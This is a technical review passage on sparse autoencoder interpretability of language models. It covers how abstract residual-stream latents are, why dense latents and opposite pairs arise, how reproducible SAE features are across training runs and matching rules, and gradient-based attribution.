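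Latents with abstract-sounding names can also depend on a few words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) took the latents that ranked highest as "reasoning" features and measured how much of each one's total activation came from the 30 tokens that activated it most. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, those tokens accounted for more than half of the activation in 30 to 78 percent of the latents. This does not prove that the latents are superficial, because people who are changing their minds often write "wait". Testing a latent on "Please wait by the entrance", which contains the word without the change of mind, would show whether it responds to the word alone.

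Lin and colleagues examined 25 residual latents that another team's method had selected for defending a model against jailbreaks. Of these, 21 fired almost exclusively on the first token of the prompt, whether or not the request was harmful.

Spelling still affects which latents activate in the middle of the residual stream. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, a small GPT-2 model trained on clean stories activated nearly 30 percent more latents in layer 6 when every word contained a typo. But the model had almost never seen typos, so the extra latents may reflect unfamiliar input more than a representation of spelling.

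What a dictionary reconstructs can matter as much as the site it is trained on. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several dictionaries on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, each with 65,536 latents and the same training text. One reconstructed the vector for each token, and another reconstructed the average vector over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. They then drew 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary and looked at ten passages that strongly activated each latent. A latent passed if at least six of its passages shared a concept that no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain.

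Only 17.2 percent of the token-level latents passed, compared with 34.8 percent of those trained on averages. Some of this gain is almost guaranteed, because averaging blurs the details of individual tokens. A latent for a whole passage also no longer describes what the model represents at any one token. Still, the model, layer and training text were the same in both cases, so the share of abstract latents can double without a change of site.

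### A test of the site alone

The evidence so far suggests that features became more abstract mainly because of model depth and layer position, but it is mostly indirect. A decisive experiment would train separate dictionaries on the MLP neurons, the MLP output and the residual stream after the same block of one deep model. The dictionaries would share the same training text, SAE design and number of latents, and have comparable sparsity. Repeating this at several layers, with more than one random seed, would separate the effect of the site from the effect of the layer.

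People or models that do not know which dictionary a latent comes from could then score random latents from each for abstractness. Translations, paraphrases and misleading words would test this better than descriptions of top examples. If the neuron dictionaries became just as abstract towards the middle of the model, the change of site could not explain the difference between the two Anthropic studies. If the residual dictionaries were consistently more abstract in the same layers, the change of site could explain part of the difference.

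A residual-stream latent may represent something that an attention head or an earlier MLP computed, so a fair comparison would also require looking for each abstract residual-stream feature in the MLP dictionaries of earlier layers.

No published study appears to include this experiment in full. Researchers could do part of it without training new dictionaries, by applying the entropy measure of Lin and colleagues to Gemma Scope's dictionaries for all three of its sites. The comparison with neurons would require new dictionaries.

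## Why do some residual features fire on so many tokens?

Dictionaries for the residual stream usually contain some latents that fire on 10 to 50 percent of all tokens, even though dictionary learning assumes that most features are absent from most text. These dense latents are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and Anthropic's interpretability team often assumed they were noise.

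L0 is the sum of all the latents' densities, so a latent that is active on 40 percent of tokens adds 0.4 to it. Together, 400 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand add the same amount, and even that rate was high by the standards of the one-layer study.

Training tolerates this because the usual penalties do not single out density. Suppose training charges $\lambda$ for each active latent, as it did for the Gemma Scope dictionaries. A latent that fires with activation $f$, along a direction that no other latent covers, lowers the squared error by $f^2$. If it fires on a share $p$ of tokens, including it lowers the loss when

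$$p \times \text{average } f^2 > p \times \lambda$$

where the average covers the tokens on which it fires. The $p$ cancels, so only the strength of the activations matters. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about the dictionary as a whole. A penalty on L0 depends on the average firing frequency of the latents and ignores how widely the frequencies are spread.

### Position in GPT-2 small

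Gao and colleagues inspected the densest latents in several dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which they had trained in different ways. The same few latents kept recurring:

| Latent | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Activation rises through the passage | About 40% |
| Activation falls through the passage, skipping the first token | About 35% |
| First token | About 30% |
| Repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves | About 20% |

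Together, these four add about 1.25 to L0. The researchers suspect that the two position latents would fire on even more tokens if the TopK rule did not cut off their weaker activations.

Despite its label, the first-token latent fires mostly on later tokens. Only 1.6 percent of tokens come first in the 64-token passages, so about 95 percent of the latent's activations must fall on later ones, where they are much weaker and seem to have no pattern. Gao and colleagues think these weaker activations are interference from other features whose directions overlap with this latent's.

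The first token is also a problem for dictionaries because its residual vector is more than ten times as long as those at other positions in most layers of GPT-2 small. Earlier research had linked these long vectors to attention heads, which attend to the first token when they have little use for the others. If an SAE made errors of the same relative size everywhere, a vector ten times as long would contribute 100 times as much squared error. One such vector among 64 would then account for about 61 percent of the total. Gao and colleagues avoid this by scaling every vector to the same length before training. Their dictionaries reconstruct the first position with unusually low relative error, but using the reconstruction there still harms the model's predictions unusually badly.

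Position has a simpler source at the start of GPT-2 small, where the model adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding. Chughtai and Lau studied a dictionary trained on that sum in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* (2024). They could generate every possible input by pairing each token with each position, and they found that almost every latent depended on only the token or only the position. About 50 of the 24,576 latents tracked position. Most of these were active over a short range of positions, and a few were dedicated to the first positions.

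These latents need not be dense. The dictionary was trained on 128-token passages, so if 50 latents divided the positions evenly between them, each would fire on about 2 percent of tokens. The dictionaries for layer 8 have two broad position latents, while this one has many narrow ones. The same kind of information can therefore produce dense or fairly sparse latents, depending on how the model represents it and how the SAE divides it up.

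In longer passages, the narrow latents also failed beyond position 128, firing as if the token were much earlier in the text. Latents for particular tokens misfired too, and one that should detect arrows such as "->" fired on "leep". Newer models do not add learned position vectors to the stream, and dictionaries for Pythia, which encodes position differently, do not seem to have this problem.

### Removing the dense directions and training again

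In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training creates dense latents or finds something that was already there. They trained a TopK dictionary on the residual stream at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B (layer 25) and identified the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They then set each activation vector's component in that subspace to zero and trained a new dictionary on what remained. If the training method itself produced dense latents, the new dictionary should have had them too, but it had almost none.

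As a control, the team removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. A dictionary trained on the resulting activations still had many dense latents. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents, which stabilized within about 100,000 steps.

The control matched the number of latents but not the amount of activity removed, which was probably much larger for the dense latents. The experiment is still good evidence that dense latents come from particular directions in the residual stream. It cannot show that the model uses those directions, because a strong component that did not affect later layers would give the same result.

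### Two latents for one line

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compare each latent $i$ with every other latent $j$ and take the highest product of two cosine similarities:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos\!\left(e_i, e_j\right) \cdot \cos\!\left(d_i, d_j\right)$$

Here $e$ is a latent's encoder direction and $d$ is its decoder direction. If the cosines for a pair are −0.97 and −0.98, the score is 0.95. Two near-copies of one latent would also score highly, but the researchers checked and found none. Most latents that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens score above 0.9. The pattern holds for both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, and for both GPT-2 small and Gemma.

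Such pairs make sense if the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative. An SAE's activations cannot be negative, so one latent can only cover one side of zero. Suppose the activation at a site varies along a single direction $v$, and the SAE ignores anything below 0.3. Latent A has direction $v$ and latent B has direction $-v$:

| Position along $v$ | Latent A | Latent B | Reconstruction |
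|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| −1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | −1.6 |

Each latent fires on two of the five tokens, so the pair adds 0.8 to L0 and reconstructs the line almost perfectly. The SAE could also use a single latent if its bias moved the origin to −1.6. That latent's activations would be 3.6, 2.5, 1.5, 0.4 and 0, which also adds 0.8 to L0. But they sum to 8.0, compared with 5.7 for the pair, so an L1 penalty favours the pair.

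*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this explanation, using a toy model with data along a single line. In this account, opposite pairs follow from the training objective and show little about the model except that it varies along that line.

*AbsTopK* (2025) proposes letting latents take either sign. Its SAE keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent both ends of a scale. Dorrell reports that the opposite pairs disappear with this design. In the example above, though, a single signed latent would still fire on four of the five tokens. The latent stays dense because the quantity it represents is rarely near zero.

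Gao and colleagues had noticed opposite latents earlier but interpreted them differently. In their dictionaries, the less dense latent in a pair always seemed uninterpretable, and they conjectured that it cancelled spurious activations in the other, a sign that optimisation had failed. Cancellation requires both latents to fire on the same token, but *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), a workshop paper that preceded the work of Sun and colleagues, reports that most dense latents never fire together with their opposite. This suits cancellation less well than the explanation that the two latents represent opposite directions along one line, although cancellation could still have occurred in the dictionaries that Gao and colleagues examined.

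### What the dense latents in Gemma represent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents in Gemma Scope's residual dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B into six classes. They chose a cutoff for each class, and they warn that the automated tests are imperfect.

| Class | Criterion | Where it appears | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, in absolute value, with distance from a text boundary | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10; whole context throughout | None |
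| Context-binding | Over 75% of changes under steering go the right way | Middle layers | Steering |
| Output entropy ("nullspace") | Over 0.2 of the encoder vector in the ten output directions with least effect | Mainly the last layers | Ablation |
| Initial letter | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share a first letter | Final layer | None |
| Part of speech | AUC above 0.75 for predicting when the latent fires | Early layers | None |
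| Principal component | Cosine above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | One pair, consistently | None |

Some latents seem to track a token's position relative to the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the input. Researchers measured how far each token's residual vector extends along the latent's direction, whether or not the latent fired, in 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. Adding extra line breaks did not disrupt a paragraph latent, so it seems to track real paragraphs. Unlike GPT-2, Gemma 2 doesn't add position vectors to the residual stream, so it must compute this information. The model plausibly keeps such a signal available on every token because the chance of a full stop, for example, depends on how long the sentence already is.

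Most grammatical categories poorly predicted when the dense latents fired. The researchers then grouped nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as "meaningful words", and the AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose to about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. They chose this grouping after narrower ones failed, so a test on new latents would be stronger evidence. In one pair of opposite latents at layer 2, one fires on meaning-heavy words and the other fires on proper nouns and words such as "the" and "in".

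In the final layer, 114 latents each promote or suppress tokens that share an initial letter, and 21 of these latents are dense. One for the letter R fires on 16 percent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. A more specific latent for "br" fires on only 0.6 percent. These results come from the weights alone, which are as informative here as in the one-layer model because no later layer can change a direction's effect.

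**Output entropy** measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The matrix that produces the tokens' scores barely responds to some directions in the residual stream, which together form its approximate nullspace. A component in these directions has little direct effect on the scores, but it makes the vector longer, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else. If it doubles the vector's length, scores of 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the probability of the higher-scoring token falls from 88 to 73 percent.

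Only 0.4 percent of the latents at layer 25 meet the criterion for this class, but three quarters of those are dense, and they make up 40 percent of the dictionary's dense latents. The activity of one opposite pair correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's output. Ablating the pair lowered entropy, but the effect was much smaller when the normalisation factor was frozen at its original value, as the explanation predicts. Some other latents in the class had almost no effect on entropy. The paper suggests that these may carry the signal that makes attention heads attend to the first token.

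**Principal component.** The fuller study found that one pair of dense latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents have little relation to even the top five. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity neither removed that pair nor added many more like it. These results only partly support *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (2025), another early workshop paper, which reported that dense latents align with the few directions with the most variance.

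The figures for the letter and entropy classes imply a little over 100 dense latents among the 16,384 at layer 25. Since each fires on more than a tenth of tokens, together they add at least ten to L0. The share of latents that are dense is steady from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Dense latents span a similar subspace across layers 0 to 4 and a different, stable one across layers 10 to 22, which changes again near the output.

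### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

Some dense latents in the middle layers fire on long runs of consecutive tokens. When the topic changes, they stop firing and their opposites start. In one text, a latent at layer 12 fires on facts about a casino, and its opposite fires on the search for a buyer. In another text, one of these two latents fires on the part about healthcare and the other on the part about a press conference.

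Sun and colleagues tested by steering whether these directions influence what the model writes. They gave Gemma at least 400 tokens of a text and collected the phrases on which each latent had fired. At the last token, they removed the residual stream's component along the pair's line and added one of the two directions at twice the strength it had reached earlier in that text. A language model then judged whether the continuation resembled the first latent's phrases, the second's, or neither clearly. For one pair, when steering changed this judgement, the change was toward the intended latent 81.5 percent of the time.

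The judge also made the comparison using phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts. The table shows how often it answered "unclear", for three of the 11 highest-scoring pairs and on average:

| Pair | Phrases from the same text | Phrases from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 (casino example) | 4.3% | 71.1% |
| Layer 13 (lowest rate with other texts) | 2.8% | 53.1% |
| Layer 14 (highest rate with other texts) | 4.7% | 79.8% |
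| Average of all 11 | 3.8% | 68.9% |

If each latent had one recognisable meaning, phrases from other texts should have worked nearly as well. The paper proposes instead that the pair works like a register, a storage slot whose contents change. The direction would mark which of two topics is current, and the text would determine what those topics are. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, responds to the same thing across languages. A pair that worked like a register would also fail the usual automated test of interpretability, which requires one explanation that holds in every text.

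Phrases from the same text share names and vocabulary with the continuation, however, so even a latent with a fixed meaning might produce some gap between the two columns. Testing a set of ordinary sparse latents would show how large that gap is. The pairs could also represent something general that is hard to put into words, which the authors accept they can't rule out. When a language model tried to explain the casino latent from five examples in one text, it gave answers such as the band Greta Van Fleet. Its descriptions from five examples in different texts were as vague as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

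### Artefact, signal or poor fit?

The evidence that dense latents are an artefact is strongest for dictionaries that can use many latents at once. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-2 small dictionaries with 512 active latents per token learned many dense latents and were noticeably harder to interpret. The model's residual stream has only 768 dimensions. With so many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning the directions that explain the most variance, whether or not they are sparse. This does not explain the few dense latents that recur in much sparser dictionaries.

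For those, the retraining experiment makes it unlikely that they are purely artefacts. The entropy pair is the clearest case of a real dense signal, because ablating it affected the model's output through the predicted mechanism. There is also good evidence that the stream at least contains position information. But a real signal can still be a poor match for a sparse code. For example, the amount of text since the last paragraph break is a single quantity with many possible values, and an SAE has to represent it with latents that are on or off on any given token.

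SAE training is also less likely to find the right directions for dense signals. Suppose two sparse signals lie at right angles and seldom occur together. If the SAE's axes are rotated by 45 degrees, it needs two latents to reconstruct a signal that should need only one, so training favours the correct axes. If both signals are present on almost every token, either set of axes needs about two active latents, so L0 doesn't favour the correct one. This may be why Sun and colleagues had trouble separating sentence latents from paragraph latents. It also fits the workshop finding that different training runs recover the same dense subspace but not the same dense latents.

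Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. If so, the description "features, not bugs" would apply to only some dense latents. Their detailed analysis covers only one model, with one dictionary size and sparsity setting per layer.

Whether to remove dense latents depends on which explanation is right. Smith and colleagues tried a penalty that grows faster for latents that fire often. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, it has the form

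$$\lambda \sum_i \left( p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0} \right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term begins to dominate. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on 40 percent of tokens costs $2.0\lambda$ instead of $0.4\lambda$, while the cost of one that fires on 0.1 percent barely changes. In dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, this largely eliminated the dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse at the same L0. Interpretability, weighted by how often each latent fires, stayed about the same or improved.

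Four latents that each fire on 10 percent of tokens would incur a penalty of only $0.8\lambda$, so splitting one dense latent into several narrower ones also lowers the penalty. The DeepMind team raised this possibility themselves and were unsure whether dense latents should be removed at all. If the model does store a continuous quantity, splitting it across latents makes the dictionary look sparser but describe the model less accurately. Sun and colleagues suggest dedicating parts of the SAE to dense subspaces, which would avoid this tradeoff.

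### Dense latents in dictionaries for the MLP

Dense latents also appear outside the residual stream. Anthropic had already produced many very active latents on the MLP neurons of the one-layer model by changing the sparsity penalty. In April 2025, Brian Chen and Joshua Batson of Anthropic examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary that reads the residual stream and predicts the outputs of MLPs in several layers. They were surprised that, in a dictionary with 30 million features, those for common things had not split into rarer ones.

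They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten. One responds to content words, others to line breaks and commas, and two concern whether a sentence could end at the current token. The content-word feature resembles some dense latents that Sun and colleagues found in the residual stream, but the others had no clear counterpart there.

The transcoder's dense features do not form opposite pairs. The two about sentence endings have nearly complementary meanings, but the cosine similarity between their outputs is only −0.14. Chen and Batson see no reason to expect pairs. An SAE latent reconstructs part of a vector, so a signed quantity needs one latent for positive values and another for negative values. A transcoder feature describes a step from an MLP's input to its output, and opposite inputs need not have opposite effects.

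This comparison changes the site, the type of dictionary and the model, so it cannot show how much the residual stream itself contributes to density. A closer test could use Gemma Scope's dictionaries to count dense latents and opposite pairs at the MLP output and in the residual stream of the same model. This would show whether the MLPs write these signals anew in each layer or the stream mostly carries them forward.

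## Does a second training run find the same features?

If dictionary learning finds features that a model really has, repeating the work should find the same ones. Researchers can repeat it by training a new model or by training a new dictionary on the original model. The one-layer study changed both at once, so its result does not separately establish whether a new model learns the same features or whether a new dictionary recovers them.

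### Two models

Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer on the same data from different random weights, and trained dictionaries on the MLP neurons of both models. To match the features, they ran both models on the same 41 million tokens and paired each feature in A/1 with the feature of the second model whose activations correlated most with its own. They could not compare the features' directions, because the twelfth neuron of one model does not correspond to the twelfth neuron of the other.

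The Arabic-script feature has a correlation of 0.91 with its best match in the second transformer's dictionary. That match also fires on Arabic script and makes the model more likely to predict it. The median correlation with the best match is 0.72 for features in A/1 and 0.46 for neurons. This comparison slightly favours the features, since each has 4,096 possible matches and each neuron has 512. A low correlation may mean that the second transformer never learned the feature, or that the two dictionaries split the same features differently. Comparing two dictionaries trained on the same transformer would show how much of the mismatch comes from dictionary learning alone.

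Two features that fire together can still have quite different logit weights. For the Arabic pair, the correlation between the weights is only 0.23. Another pair fires on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Its activations have a correlation of 0.98, but its logit weights are negatively correlated. Both features strongly promote the full stop that comes next, but their weights for all other tokens are small and unrelated, and there are so many of these tokens that they dominate the correlation. The researchers therefore multiplied each activation by the feature's weight for the token that followed. Similarity on this measure agreed well with similarity of activations.

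Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on the residual streams of different models. They paired features by activation correlation, which required both models to split text into the same tokens. They discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no word in common among the five tokens that activated each feature most strongly, and cases where several features had the same partner. About 20 percent of the pairs usually remained.

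For those, they measured whether the features were arranged similarly in the two models. Their main measure, SVCCA, finds the linear combinations of the two sets of decoder directions that correlate best and averages the correlations.

| Models | Layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B and its chat version | 12 and 12 | About 50% | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B | 11 and 21 | 10–30% | 0.70 |
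| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.3 |

Pairing features at random gave scores below 0.01 for the two Gemma comparisons. Middle layers matched best, and the first layer matched no better than chance. These results are good evidence that different models share some features and arrange them similarly. They do not show that models share most of their features, because the scores exclude every pair that failed the filters.

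### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Both dictionaries had 32,768 latents, so only their random starting weights differed.

To find shared latents, they ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. For dictionaries with 131,072 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. As they trained more dictionaries, the fraction of latents found in at least one other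 dictionary rose slowly. With nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia MLP, about 35 percent of the latents in one still appeared in none of the other eight.

Latents without a counterpart were harder to explain on average, but some had very good explanations. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, yet its similarity to its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A researcher who trained only the second dictionary might never have found it.

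Other studies found much more agreement. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of equal size for GPT-2 small and matched 94 percent of the latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. On average, a latent had a match in about three quarters of the other dictionaries.

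| Study | Model | Site | Latents | Average share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | MLP | 131,072 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | MLP output, sixth layer | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Residual stream, layer 7 | 16,384 | About 75% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Residual stream, layer 8 | Several sizes | 94% |

It would be a mistake to conclude from this table that the residual stream gives more reproducible features. The dictionaries also differ in size, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger ones overlap less. They differ in design as well. Leask and colleagues used the original design, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, which is much less sensitive to the starting weights than TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs at one site, calling a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs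 and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent:

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |

The first two rows reconstruct the stream about equally well, so worse reconstruction does not explain the ReLU dictionary's greater stability. But the ReLU dictionary needs almost three times as many active latents. The one-layer study also used ReLU and an L1 penalty, which probably helped its features match features from another run.

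In TopK sparse autoencoders, allowing more active latents makes the dictionary less reproducible. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64 percent of features were stable with 64 active latents, 56 percent with 128, and almost none with 256. Longer training makes more features stable, but in the GPT-2 experiments the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after ten billion tokens.

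### What counts as a match?

The share of matching latents also depends on the matching rule. Suppose a site has two dimensions, one for code in general and one for whatever distinguishes Python from other languages. Two Python tokens have the activation vectors (2, 1) and (1, 0.5), and two tokens from the language C have (2, 0) and (1, 0). Two training runs produce these dictionaries, with all biases at zero:

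| Latent | On the Python tokens | On the C tokens | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, Python | 2.24 and 1.12 | 0 and 0 | (0, 2.24) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| Run 1, C | 0 and 0 | 2 and 1 | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Run 2, Python | 1 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Run 2, code | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all four vectors perfectly. Run 1 uses one latent for each language, while run 2 uses one for code and adds another when the code is Python. If the latents are inactive on the rest of a large corpus, the similarities are approximately:

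| Run 1 latent | Run 2 latent | Encoder cosine | Decoder cosine | Activation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Python | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Python | Code | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| C | Code | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| C | Python | −0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

By activation correlation, the best partner for run 1's Python latent is run 2's Python latent. By decoder cosine, it is the code latent. With a threshold of 0.7, the share of run 1's latents that have a match can be anything from all to none:

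- **Nearest decoder direction:** both latents match the code latent, so the share is 100 percent. Starting from run 2 instead, it is 50 percent, because its Python latent has no close neighbour in run 1.
- **One-to-one pairing of decoder directions:** the C latent takes the code latent, leaving the two Python latents with a cosine of 0.45. The share is 50 percent.
- **The rule of Paulo and Belrose:** the encoder and decoder pairings agree, but each pair falls below 0.7 on one of them. The share is zero.

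*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the reconstruction is perfect. For example, if one latent covers the weak activations along a direction and another covers the strong ones, their decoder cosine is 1 but they never fire together. Latents for two directions at right angles have a decoder cosine of 0, but their activations are identical if the directions always occur at equal strength.

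They also consider similarity of effects on the model's output. If the output depends linearly on the site, with a matrix $J$, then

$$\text{similarity of effects} = \text{similarity of activations} \times \cos(J d_j,\ J d_k)$$

where $d_j$ and $d_k$ are the decoder directions. Because $J$ can change angles, two nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects. Later layers of a deep model are not linear, so there the formula is only an approximation for small changes.

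The disagreement seems smaller in real dictionaries than in these examples. Leask and colleagues found that decoder cosine accounted for 87 percent of the variation in activation similarity among GPT-2 latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of matches when they matched each latent to its nearest direction instead of pairing latents one to one, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues.

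The threshold remains a matter of judgement. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, based on how transferring a latent from one dictionary to another affected reconstruction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the share above 0.7 and the result under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which makes it easier to compare with other papers. However, it ignores the sign of the cosine, so two latents that point in opposite directions can count as a match.

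### MLP and residual stream in the same model

Paulo and Belrose compared MLP and residual-stream dictionaries with the same ratio of latents to width. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, a family of small open models, the MLP dictionaries overlapped more between training runs, but in Pythia they did not. Three models are too few to explain the difference, but the results give no reason to think that moving to the residual stream makes features more reproducible.

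Their MLP dictionaries reconstruct the layer's output, so the comparison does not cover dictionaries trained on the neurons. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that it used the same random seed for all its dictionaries at the two sites, so those dictionaries cannot add to the evidence either.

### Latents that do not come back

Gerasimov and colleagues tested what unstable latents contribute by deleting four of them for every stable one, since unstable latents fire less than half as often. Deleting the stable latents still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. A second dictionary therefore tends to recover the latents that contribute most to both. Explanations of unstable latents also mentioned word fragments much more often than explanations of stable ones.

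Unstable latents from different runs lie largely in the same subspace, even though few match individually, so they are not pure noise. A test on artificial data shows how this can happen. It used 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for the features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Some unstable latents in GPT-2 may arise the same way, although their subspace is much less confined, with an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the residual stream's width.

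Reproducibility also distinguishes trained models from random ones better than explanation scores do. When the team trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still received good explanations, but very few were stable across training runs.

### Are there canonical units?

Even perfect agreement between runs would not show that a dictionary had found the model's basic parts. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They found 94 percent agreement between dictionaries of equal size, which suggests that the set is nearly unique for a fixed size and design. Their main objections to calling it canonical come from comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

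One test of completeness added latents from a dictionary of 1,536 latents to a dictionary of 768. Latents that resembled something in the smaller dictionary usually made its reconstruction worse, because it then counted the same information twice. Latents with no close counterpart, such as one that fires on the phrase "make sure", usually improved it, and adding all of them reduced the squared error by almost 10 percent. Larger dictionaries thus split the features they share with smaller ones and also find some that the smaller ones miss.

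To test whether latents can be split into smaller parts, the team trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, versus 20 percent by chance.

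The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes the Einstein latent may lie outside these parts. The meta-SAE's size was also a choice, and the parts it found closely resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. They are better evidence that large dictionaries combine simpler features than that those features are the model's basic units. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task. When they used single latents to classify text in eight datasets, the relationship between dictionary size and accuracy varied by dataset.

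## How can one tell whether the model uses a residual feature?

A latent can reappear in every training run and still not affect the model's predictions, because dictionary training does not measure what later layers use. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something and have no function.

Whether the model uses a feature is a bigger concern in the residual stream than in an MLP. A feature of MLP neurons describes something one layer has just computed, and training is unlikely to dedicate neurons to a result that nothing uses. The stream also carries information written earlier, which stays there unless some layer removes it. For example, if layer 3 writes a signal that only layer 5 uses, a dictionary trained on the stream after layer 8 may still have a latent that captures that signal very well.

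A dictionary can also miss important features. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Features that Make a Difference* that ordinary training tends to neglect features with small activations, even if they strongly influence the output. Suppose feature A has a strength of 3 and changes a logit by 0.01 per unit, while feature B has a strength of 0.3 and changes it by 2 per unit. Leaving out A adds 9 to the squared error but changes the logit by only 0.03, while leaving out B adds only 0.09 to the error but changes the logit by 0.6. If the sparsity penalty is 0.1 per active latent, training will keep A and drop B. Olmo and colleagues propose training the dictionary with gradients, which measure influence on the output.

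### From logit weights to gradients

A feature in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet has no fixed logit weights like those in the one-layer model, because half of Sonnet's layers lie between the feature and the output.

Templeton and colleagues instead estimate the effect separately for each prompt. They choose two possible next tokens, A and B, with logits $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$. If $r$ is the residual vector at one token of the prompt, the attribution of feature $i$ at that token is

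$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i \left( d_i \cdot \nabla_r (\ell_A - \ell_B) \right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_r$ gives the rate at which the logit difference changes with each entry of $r$. Its dot product with the decoder direction $d_i$ gives the rate of change along the feature. Multiplying this by the activation $f_i$ estimates how much the difference would fall if the feature were switched off. Using a difference cancels any effect that raises both tokens' logits equally. The average logit over all tokens can also replace $\ell_B$.

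On the neurons of the one-layer model, the gradient would be the same for every input, apart from the rescaling in the final normalisation, so the attribution would be $f_i$ times the difference between two of the feature's logit weights. In a deep model, the gradient changes with the text, so each attribution holds for only one prompt and one token position.

One could multiply feature directions by the model's weights to see how features in different layers connect. Templeton and colleagues worried that, because of superposition, many of these connections would be only interference between overlapping features. This was one reason they preferred attribution, which considers only the features active on the prompt.

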